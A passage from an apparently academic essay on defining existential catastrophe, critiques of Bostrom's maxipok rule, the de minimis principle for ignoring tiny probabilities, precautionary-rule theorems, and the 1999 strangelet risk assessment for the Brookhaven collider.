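A hypothetical takeover shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Suppose the future is worth 100 as things stand and would be worth 0 after extinction, and a dictator seizes the whole world. There is a 30% chance that rebels overthrow him and the future regains its full value, and a 70% chance that his regime lasts forever and the future is worth only 5. The expected value after the takeover is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5, or 33.5, so the takeover loses 66.5% of the future's expected value. That makes it an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss, but not if it is 90%. The takeover would meet the 90% threshold only if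 the rebels' chance of success were below about 5%, whereas it would meet the 50% threshold at any chance below about 47%.

Published risk figures would change as well. If the chance of extinction this century were 1% and the chance of this takeover were 4%, an analyst using a 50% threshold would report a 5% existential risk, and one using a 90% threshold would report 1%.

Because the definition uses expected value, the takeover still counts at 50% even if the rebels later win. Greaves also considers a definition based on the value the world actually loses. Under that definition, nobody could tell during the dictatorship whether an existential catastrophe had occurred. Helping a stranger across the road could also be an existential catastrophe if it led, through an unforeseeable chain of events, to a permanent tyranny.

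She distinguishes causing a loss from revealing one. If advanced AI had secretly made a dictatorship permanent, people might hope to overthrow it until they discovered the truth. The discovery would sharply lower their estimate of the future's value, but the takeover would have caused the loss. She therefore calculates V<sub>C</sub> from what an event would cause, ignoring anything else it would reveal.

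Her preferred version also requires the loss to be permanent. Without that condition, it would include a case in which a sadist briefly created and tortured an astronomical number of people, after which life returned to normal. She thinks excluding such a case may help because the realistic dangers all involve lasting losses.

### The maxipok rule

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people who want to do the most good from an impartial standpoint should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Because the rule treats all OK outcomes alike, the definition of existential catastrophe determines what its followers try to prevent.

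MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Beyond Existential Risk* that the rule can recommend the worse of two options. They imagine a future in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If extinction is worth 0 and civilisation without the world government is worth 1, the options compare as follows.

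| Option | Chance of survival | Value given survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Maxipok recommends the world government, though its expected value is lower. To show why, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With b for the baseline and x for the action, the change in expected value is

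(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

The first term is the gain from the change in the chance of survival, here 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The second is the gain from the change in value given survival, here 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. Maxipok includes only the first term, but the total is −0.04.

The world government is the better choice only if the extinction risk it removes is above 5%. This is the break-even probability C/(eL) when the cost C is 0.05, the effectiveness e is 1 because the precaution removes the whole risk, and the loss L is 1.

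Lowering Greaves's fraction doesn't fix maxipok. At 3%, the world government would count as an existential catastrophe, so a follower of maxipok would reject it. But they would then have to treat a 5% loss as no better than extinction. Given a choice between a 9% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the world government, they would accept the risk of extinction, even though its expected loss is 9% of the future's value, compared with 0.5% for the world government.

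MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, applies a similar split to the whole future. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but that the future would then achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Achieving the best feasible future whenever humanity survives would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of survival from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. But the 10% is a philosopher's judgement, and MacAskill accepts that surviving futures are probably harder to improve than catastrophes are to prevent, so he concludes only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority.

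With these figures, whether an event counts as existential also depends on the baseline used to measure the loss. If the baseline is the best feasible future, an ordinary surviving civilisation has lost 90% of the possible value, and might count as an existential catastrophe even though nothing went wrong. Greaves measures loss against present expectations, which are 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible value. An event that halved those expectations would meet a 50% threshold, although the loss would be only 4% of the best feasible value.

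### Do possible futures cluster?

Maxipok ignores differences among surviving futures, which would matter little if those futures were all worth about the same. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strong version of the claim that futures divide this way Dichotomy. It holds that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and that no action can move it anywhere else.

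Two hypothetical distributions show why this matters for the cut-off. The first is clustered, with a 20% chance of a future worth at most 2% of the best feasible one and an 80% chance of a future worth at least 98%. In the second, every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

| Distribution | Chance of losing more than 50% | Chance of losing more than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 20% | 20% |
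| Evenly spread | 50% | 10% |

If futures cluster into good and bad, the measured risk is the same at almost any cut-off. The priority is also clear: moving all the bad futures to the good cluster gains about 20 percentage points of value, while improving futures within their clusters gains at most 2. If futures are evenly spread, raising the cut-off from a 50% loss of value to a 90% loss divides the measured risk by five. Improving a future from 30% to 45% of the best future's value would be a large gain, but it would not change the measured risk at either cut-off.

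#### Convergence

One argument for clustering, which Bostrom suggested, is that any sufficiently good civilisation would gradually approach the best path. A version from economics assumes that people's selfish wants run out before their moral ones. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and y the number they spend on doing good. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds about 1/x, while an extra dollar spent on doing good adds 0.001, so they spend everything beyond the first $1,000 on doing good. Someone with $1 million would give away 99.9% of it. In a sufficiently rich future, even people who cared only slightly about morality would devote nearly everything to it.

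MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied. A person may want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. If many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who do spend on their ideals may have mistaken ones and, for example, build endless temples to a favourite god. An immortal dictator could learn what is truly valuable and not care, or could avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind. These replies are convincing, because the argument works only if people converge even when they have the means to avoid it.

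#### A ceiling on value

Clustering might also follow if value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach. Suppose the value of a future is tanh(W), where W is its total wellbeing on some scale. This function rises steadily at first, then levels off towards 1. It is 0.995 when W is 3 and almost exactly 1 when W is 30, so ten times the wellbeing adds only 0.5% to the value. The idea has some appeal, because a hundred billion free and happy people living on an unspoilt Earth sounds close to the best possible future.

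The ceiling must, however, be low enough that most surviving futures come near it, but high enough that the present world does not, since humanity would otherwise have little left to lose. A more serious difficulty is that badness does not seem to have a limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. Terrible futures would therefore vary enormously in value, and making one less terrible could matter more than preventing extinction. On this view, if vast suffering were even slightly likely, humanity's survival could have negative expected value, and the advice to maximise the chance of survival would be wrong.

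#### Extremely good uses of resources

The best use of a given amount of matter and energy might produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. If so, a civilisation that didn't pursue that use would be nearly worthless by comparison, even if it seemed pleasant.

The evidence comes from human experience and is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may follow a similar pattern, which would make extreme peaks rarer. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. A factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand,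 though humans did not evolve to be happy, and other minds might have much higher peaks.

#### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best uses of resources are extremely good, the future could have an intermediate value because different groups might control different parts of space. If those who pursued the best uses held 30% of the star systems and the rest produced little of value, the future would be worth about 30% of the best one. MacAskill and Assadi consider this a general objection to Dichotomy, because the share could take any value. The objection is strongest when there are only a few groups. With thousands of independent groups, good and bad choices might average out to nearly the same total in every surviving future. Futures would then cluster near zero or near some middling value, and survival would again matter most.

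They also argue that uncertainty about Dichotomy weakens it. Someone who gives equal credence to the two distributions in the table should put the chance of losing more than half the value at 35% and more than 90% at 15%, so the cut-off still matters. This average assumes that the best futures are equally good in both cases. If they were vastly better in the clustered case, that case could dominate the decision even if it were unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi reply that such reasoning favours ever more extreme theories, with no natural place to stop.

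### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom presented maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a counterexample does not necessarily refute it. A fairer test would compare it with other rules that people could follow. Maxipok has a practical advantage because it is probably easier for rival governments to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

Maxipok can also work as a rule of thumb under a much weaker assumption than Dichotomy. A lock-in is an event after which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. Perhaps most lock-ins that predictably make the future worse would leave it worth less than 10% of what it otherwise would be. If so, most of these lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and anyone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The world government, with its 5% loss, would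 be an unusual case.

This claim is easier to accept than Dichotomy, but it is still a guess about institutions that do not yet exist, and its usefulness depends on Greaves's fraction. If a typical bad lock-in destroys 70% of the future's value, followers of maxipok will try to prevent it when the fraction is 50% and ignore it when the fraction is 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi, who consider a lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, propose that we also pay attention to "grand challenges". These are events for which the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, a threshold 500 times lower than Greaves's 50%. Such a low threshold is safer here than in maxipok because it is used only to select issues for attention, without assuming that they are all equally bad.

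### Definitions that do not depend on a theory of value

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) objects to definitions based on lost value or potential because someone has to decide what is valuable. It argues that the field has mostly relied on three views that few people hold all at once. Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable for humans to develop into enhanced or digital beings, total utilitarianism seeks the greatest sum of wellbeing, and strong longtermism gives priority to effects on the distant future. In one survey the paper cites, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism.

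Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. People who value equality or virtue more than growth might consider that society a success.

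Ord hopes to avoid such disputes by postponing them. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a low level and then take its time to reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. They accept that almost everyone would agree about some outcomes, such as extinction, but expect less agreement about others.

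They also complain that nobody could replicate a risk assessment based on these definitions, which don't specify how severe, how probable or how likely to be permanent a loss must be. Greaves's fraction sets a numerical threshold for severity, but applying it still requires an estimate of how valuable each possible future would be. Two assessors who both use 50% can therefore disagree about whether a billion years without technological progress qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

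Cremer and Kemp propose studying how likely extinction and global catastrophes are separately from how bad they would be and what kind of society is worth having. This would make published figures easier to interpret. They note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although his figure also covers collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia.

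The separation works well for estimating probabilities, since an epidemiologist can study whether a pandemic could kill everyone without an opinion about utilitarianism. It is less help to someone allocating a budget, who has to judge how bad each outcome would be to choose between reducing a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of permanent dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with a list of dystopias that most moral views reject, but such a list would help only with the clearest cases.

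Even extinction is hard to define without value judgements. Greaves points out that humans evolving into another species, or being replaced by equally intelligent and sentient successors, would not necessarily be a loss. The best extinction-based definition she finds is the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The words "premature", "intelligent" and "sentient" all reflect judgements about what matters.

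She also acknowledges that people dispute whether extinction would be very bad. On some views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist are not worse off. Other views give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or hold that humans do so much harm to animals that the world would be better without them. Greaves assumes for simplicity that extinction would be enormously bad, and her definition depends on that assumption. If painless extinction would mean losing only 10 units of value, a disaster that lost 9.5 would be existential even at a fraction of 90%. If extinction would be an improvement, V<sub>0</sub> − V<sub>X</sub> is negative, and an event that changed nothing would qualify, because a loss of zero is greater than a negative number. People who hold such views may still want a term for catastrophes like a permanent global tyranny, but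 Greaves says they would need to measure these catastrophes against something other than extinction.

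## How improbable must a catastrophe be before it can be ignored?

People who agree that human extinction would be an existential catastrophe can still disagree about whether a one-in-a-billion chance of it should affect a decision. The de minimis principle allows decision-makers to ignore a chance that small, however bad the outcome. Ignoring a risk differs from accepting it. A patient who takes a medicine despite a high chance of side effects has weighed them against the benefits, but an official who applies a probability threshold excludes any outcome below it before weighing the rest.

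### Why ignore small probabilities?

One reason to ignore very unlikely catastrophes is that nobody can study every conceivable harm. Another is that if very unlikely harms usually cost much more to eliminate than likelier ones, an official who ignores them will mostly reach the same decisions as one who does a full cost-benefit analysis. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, credit this second point to Mumpower, although they reject the principle themselves.

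Philosophers have a more theoretical reason for ignoring very small probabilities, which is that tiny chances of vast rewards can otherwise dominate a decision. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays you $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first toss adds ½ × $2 = $1 to the expected payment, the second adds ¼ × $4 = $1, and every later toss adds another $1, so the expected payment is infinite. Anyone who chooses by expected payment alone should give everything they own to play, although half of all games pay only $2. A player who ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 1,000 counts only the first nine tosses and values the game at about $9. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) recommends treating very small probabilities as zero because people who don't can end up needlessly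 poor.

Beckstead and Thomas (2024) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous value has an implausible consequence. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. She can trade it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work, and then make the same kind of trade again. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them she has swapped a certain year for about 2 chances in 10<sup>22</sup> of living 10<sup>50,000</sup> years. To avoid this, she must either refuse one of the trades, giving up a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

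If she ignores probabilities below one in a million, she stops after 13,808 trades. By then she has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a longer one, so the threshold limits her recklessness but doesn't prevent it. Lundgren and Stefánsson set such paradoxes aside, partly because some involve infinite sequences, which have little practical relevance. That reason doesn't apply to the tickets, because their number is finite. But the tickets don't specifically support a probability threshold, because she could also stop trading if she thought that extra years eventually added almost nothing to the value of a life.

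### Where to set the threshold

In 2002 Peterson reviewed several ways of choosing the threshold, and Lundgren and Stefánsson add to his criticisms. A fixed number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a lifetime risk of 1.00001 in a million deserves attention if a risk of 1 in a million does not. Some people would ignore artificial risks no larger than natural ones of the same kind, but natural risks such as radon gas can be worth reducing, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart.

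Others would ignore a risk if nobody could later detect whether it had caused harm. Hansson objects with an example of three substances that each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point. The first raises it from about zero, so investigators can identify the victims. The second raises it from 1% to 1.5%, so they can attribute about a third of the deaths to the substance but can't tell which ones. The third raises it from 10% to 10.5%, and they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation. The substances are equally deadly, so detectability is a poor guide to whether a risk matters.

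Peterson concluded that the threshold for ignoring a risk is vague, but that some risks clearly fall below it, such as a lifetime risk of death of 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even this depends on how many people bear the risk. In a population of 10<sup>20</sup>, it would mean 100 million expected deaths, whereas a risk of 1 in 10,000 in a village of 100 people would mean only 0.01. Fiksel's 1985 proposal, a threshold for expected loss, accounts for the number of people, but an analyst can still divide a large expected loss into parts that each fall below the threshold.

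### What a threshold leaves out

Lundgren and Stefánsson also describe two playground paints that are equally good except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child visits is below the threshold, an official who ignores it will consider the paints equally good. Yet the harmless paint is better if such a child visits and no worse otherwise. The official could use the ignored risk to break ties, but would still choose the dangerous paint if it were a cent cheaper.

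In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that the result can also depend on how one describes the possibilities. The St Petersburg player ignored every outcome after the ninth toss because each was less likely than 1 in 1,000. But the chance that the game lasts longer than nine tosses is 1 in 512, so she could not have ignored those outcomes if she had grouped them. Barrington adds that people with a threshold become indifferent to how probable or bad the ignored outcomes are. If they ignore anything less likely than one in a million, a one-in-two-million chance of extinction counts no more than the same chance of a broken window.

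Kosonen (2024), in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, shows that a trader could exploit people who ignore small probabilities. Consider a charity that ignores probabilities below 0.1%. Programme P has a 0.2% chance of saving 1 million people, and programme Q would certainly save 1,000. The charity prefers P, which saves 2,000 people on average. Now suppose neither programme can start without a permit, which the charity has a 10% chance of getting. P's overall chance of success is then 0.02%, so the charity ignores it and will pay a small fee to switch to Q. If the permit arrives, P's chance is 0.2% again and the charity will pay to switch back, having paid twice to end up with the programme it started with. It could avoid this by committing to one programme in advance, but it would then have to act against its own preference at some point.

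### One hundred products

Suppose a regulator ignores any chance of catastrophe below 1%, and one hundred companies each apply to sell a product with a 0.5% chance of causing one. The regulator would approve every product. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one product causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. That is almost forty times the threshold, even though each product is below it.

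An official who weighs benefits against expected losses avoids this problem. Let L be the loss from the catastrophe. Each product has an expected loss of 0.005L, so if the official approves only products whose benefits exceed that, the hundred together bring benefits of more than 0.5L. This is greater than the expected loss from a 39% chance of losing L.

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the problem of dividing risks creates a dilemma for anyone who uses a threshold. If small groups apply the threshold separately, they may all ignore a harm that is nearly certain. For example, a pesticide might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone in each of 5,000 towns. Every town council could ignore the risk, although the chance of at least one death across all the towns is over 99%. If a national regulator applies the threshold to the whole population instead, it has to consider the pesticide's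 long-run effects together with those of every chemical that people may introduce later. No regulator can do this, and trying would add to the work that the threshold was meant to reduce.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that Aven and Seif have defended the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". A rough forecast of the number of products may be enough to apply it. A regulator that expects about a hundred products and wants to keep the total risk below 1% could set the limit for each at 1 in 10,000. If a thousand products arrived instead, the total would be 9.5%, much worse than intended but still far below 39%. The regulator would only have to guess how many products there will be and lower the limit if the guess proves too small, without assessing future products in advance.

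In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. Winning a lottery is improbable but not abnormal, since someone has to win, whereas the failure of a well-maintained brake is abnormal because it would need an explanation. Smith holds that the failure of at least one product in a group is no less abnormal than the least abnormal of the individual failures, so if the risk from each of a hundred products can be ignored separately, their combined risk can be ignored too. Lundgren and Stefánsson object in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023) that their earlier criticisms still apply, and Smith has replied in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. His proposal removes the inconsistency between judging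 products separately and together, but this seems the wrong result for catastrophes, because the regulator could ignore a 39% chance of disaster if every product's failure were abnormal enough.

### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

The same arithmetic causes trouble for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting the skier, but you don't know whether he is causing it on purpose. Assume that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, and that the skier is innocent if he does not know what he is doing. How likely must it be that he is innocent before it is wrong to shoot him?

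If an absolute prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of violating it, it forbids far too many acts. A ban on breaking promises would forbid everything, as Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, since whatever you do might break a promise you have forgotten. If the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies. The remaining option is to apply it above some threshold of probability, say 5%. Suppose the prohibition is on killing innocent people, and two skiers on separate slopes are each about to start an avalanche, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The threshold permits you to shoot either skier, whether or not you shoot the other, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96<sup>2</sup>, or 7.8%.

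Huemer describes the reverse problem for people who think that some goals matter more than any amount of an ordinary good. Suppose that producing a masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief when the chance of success is above a threshold. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has a chance of success just below the threshold. A donor who considers them separately should give the money to the poor both times, but a donor who considers them together should support both artists, because the chance that at least one succeeds is above the threshold. Anyone who gives absolute priority to preventing extinction, but only when a project's chance of success is high enough, faces the same conflict when two projects each fall just below the threshold.

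### Thresholds for whole policies or lifetimes

A natural reply is to apply the threshold to a series of acts as a whole, so that shooting one skier makes it wrong to shoot the other. Huemer tests this idea on criminal trials. Suppose the threshold is 5%. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person passes 5% after about 1,000 convictions. After a million, at least one such punishment is practically certain. A country that applied the threshold to its whole justice system would therefore have to stop punishing people.

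Applying it to each juror's own record gives strange results too. A juror who had once convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent would need about 99% certainty of guilt to convict again, while a new member of the same jury would need only 95%.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend thresholds in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008) by arguing that moral prohibitions protect individuals, not groups. On their view, you may shoot both skiers because neither has more than a 4% chance of being innocent. Huemer objects that a limit on the risk to each individual can favour killing far more people. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer. The limit forbids shooting the man but allows the soldier to kill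 a million civilians, because each civilian's city had only a 10% chance of being chosen.

The individualist reply helps even less with global catastrophes, because they endanger the same people each time. If each of the hundred products could kill everyone, every person alive would bear the full 39% risk.

A lifetime threshold makes more sense for one person's safety. Someone who makes 50,000 car journeys, each with a seemingly negligible 1 in 10 million chance of death, faces a total chance of 0.5%, which is reason enough to wear a seat belt. It is less clear how to apply the threshold partway through life. If completed journeys count towards the total, an old driver must be more careful than a young one because of past dangers. If only future journeys count, drivers may take larger risks on each journey as they near the end of their lives. Humanity's lifetime might be very long, so even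 small annual risks could add up to more than any reasonable limit. An annual extinction risk of one in a million gives a 63% chance of extinction over a million years.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, offers a way to derive a threshold instead of stipulating one. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a game. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5, but keeping a promise is better than any such pleasure and breaking one is worse than any loss of it. If p is the probability that he promised, painting has a chance p of being worth at least 20, and the game has a chance 1 − p. When p is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some of them. He should therefore paint, and he doesn't have to decide how much pleasure a promise is worth. But 50%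 is far too high a threshold for ignoring catastrophes, since even the combined risk from the hundred products would fall below it.

### A rule that overlooks small differences

Most defenders of precaution accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for ordinary benefits. Many people, for example, support research on artificial intelligence despite warnings of catastrophe, because it might reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnosis. A precautionary rule that allows such trade-offs could either ignore small increases in risk or tolerate all risks below a fixed limit. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson proves that both kinds of rule conflict with principles he thinks any good rule for choosing policies should satisfy. His proofs require only judgements about which outcomes are more likely, not numerical probabilities.

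Start with the rule that overlooks small differences. When two policies could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither chance is negligible, it requires choosing the policy with the lower chance if the difference is large enough. Let "large enough" mean one percentage point. Stefánsson adds two conditions:

- **Weak Archimedes:** some increase in the chance of catastrophe can be at least offset by a better chance of ordinary benefits.
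- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

Now consider a government that could allow farmers to use increasing amounts of a pesticide.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Ordinary benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | smallest |
| B | 2.4% | larger than A's |
| C | 2.8% | larger than B's |
| D | 3.2% | largest |

Weak Archimedes implies that a large enough extra harvest would make B at least as good as A. The rule allows this because the risk rises by only 0.4 points. C can likewise be at least as good as B, and D at least as good as C. By transitivity, D is then at least as good as A. But D's risk is 1.2 points higher than A's, so the rule requires the government to prefer A. The rule and the two conditions therefore cannot all be right.

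The proof also requires the small increases to add up. If each acceptable increase were half the previous one, starting from 0.4 points, the total would never reach 0.8 and no contradiction would follow. Stefánsson rules this out by assuming that repeatedly adding ways for a catastrophe to occur can make it sufficiently more likely. He considers this technical assumption innocent but says that a challenge to it would be worth examining.

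#### Objections to Peterson's theorem

Peterson had published a similar theorem in 2006. It assumed a stronger trade-off condition, that a benefit can *exactly* offset some increase in the chance of catastrophe. Unlike Stefánsson's proof, it also assumed that an option is better overall if it is better in some circumstances and no worse in any other.

Steel objected to the exact balance because people often have only rough categories, such as "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic" for outcomes, or "strong", "some" and "minimal" for evidence. They cannot say how much more evidence of an excellent outcome would exactly offset slightly more evidence of a catastrophe. Stefánsson allows that Steel may have a point, but Stefánsson's condition requires only that some benefit be large enough to compensate, which people can judge without an exact measure.

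Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, questioned whether one can weigh catastrophes against ordinary goods. If they are incommensurable, there may be no amount of ordinary goods that exactly balances a catastrophe. Stefánsson replies that people can still compare incommensurable goods in some cases. There may be no fact about whether a life with 4 units of pleasure and 6 of freedom is better than one with 6 of pleasure and 4 of freedom. But a life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom could still be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom.

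This reply will not persuade someone who thinks that no benefit can ever justify a higher chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson finds that view too implausible to discuss. It would forbid a vaccine that saved millions of lives if producing it made a catastrophic laboratory accident even slightly more likely.

Boyer-Kassem also objected that Peterson's rule considers only the most likely catastrophe for each option. Stefánsson therefore limits the rule to cases in which each option has one possible catastrophe, and argues that a general principle must be wrong if it gives wrong answers even in these simple cases. He answers the objection that decision-makers may not know every possible outcome by saying that nobody has yet formulated a precise and plausible rule for that situation. His results don't apply to people who cannot compare likelihoods.

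Steel accepts the theorem but thinks it shows which principles of standard decision theory a defender of precaution must reject. Rejecting transitivity seems to have a serious drawback, because a government could approve every step from A to D and end up with a policy it considers worse than the one it started with.

### A rule with a fixed limit

A fixed limit avoids this contradiction. If the limit is 3%, policies A, B and C are acceptable and D is worse than all of them, whatever its benefits. Nothing can compensate for raising a risk that is already at the limit, so Stefánsson weakens the trade-off condition to exclude that case.

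The difficulty appears when a policy has several parts. Stefánsson's principle of Sub-alternative Dominance requires that if each part of one policy is at least as good as the corresponding part of another, the first policy is at least as good overall. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer Boston for the whole year. The principle applies only if combining the parts doesn't change how likely or how bad their outcomes are. It doesn't imply that someone who enjoys a few drinks on any given evening should drink every evening, because the effects of drinking accumulate.

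Suppose the limit is 1% and two chemicals do not interact. For each, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3% without the chemical and 0.6% with it, and the benefits are large enough to make approval at least as good as a ban. By Sub-alternative Dominance, approving both must be at least as good as banning both. But approving both raises the total risk from about 0.6% to 1.2%, so the fixed limit requires the government to prefer banning both.

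In practice, a regulator who follows this rule has to consider all the chemicals for which anyone might ever seek approval, rather than each one when a farmer applies to use it. Similarly, a government could be doing enough to prevent environmental catastrophes in every part of the economy but not in the economy as a whole. The rule that overlooks small differences has the same defect, because many small differences can add up to a large one. A limit that varied with each decision could avoid the conflict, but Stefánsson doubts that it could offer practical guidance.

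The conflict is less damaging if the limit is meant to control total risk. The regulator can then sensibly approve one of the two chemicals and refuse the other, even though they are equally good. But approvals then become scarce, and the first applicant may use up an allowance that a more valuable chemical will need later.

### Killer strangelets

In 1999, physicists had to judge whether a tiny chance of destroying the Earth was small enough to ignore. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of strange matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet.

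Busza et al. and Dar et al. gave theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and used astronomical evidence to put upper bounds on its probability. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. If these collisions readily produced killer strangelets, the Moon would probably not have survived for 4.5 billion years, and astronomers would see more stars being destroyed.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bounds by the world population of 6 billion.

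| Bound on the risk from ten years of operation | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues called their bound of 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> "safe and stringent". Most people ignore a risk of death that small, which is roughly an American's annual chance of dying in a shark attack. But Kent argues that nobody would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that by ordinary standards of risk aversion, this small a chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel for the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, which is how one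 gets 120 deaths. But rejecting the multiplication requires a reason to give each person's small chance of death less weight when billions of people share it. Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold would provide a reason, but such a threshold would face all the objections above.

The figures are upper bounds, not estimates. Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct, and objects only to the claim that the bounds were reassuring by themselves. Busza and colleagues originally said that a bound as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this remark, they removed it and relied on the theoretical arguments instead.

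Dar and colleagues also ignored how risks accumulate. They inferred from their main bound that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, and if the risk in each were 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%.

The evidence from the Moon is also weaker than it may seem. In a note added in 2015, Kent explains that the bounds of Busza and colleagues correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is not strong evidence against a risk of that size. A risk can be excluded with 95% confidence only if it implies an average of about three or more strangelets, so the bounds at that confidence are three times as high.

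#### What bound would be enough?

Kent derived a bound he would find acceptable from British rules for nuclear waste. He reads those rules as forbidding a chance above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Killing 6 billion people is about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit for the collider would be 10<sup>−6</sup> divided by 10<sup>9</sup>, or 10<sup>−15</sup> per year.

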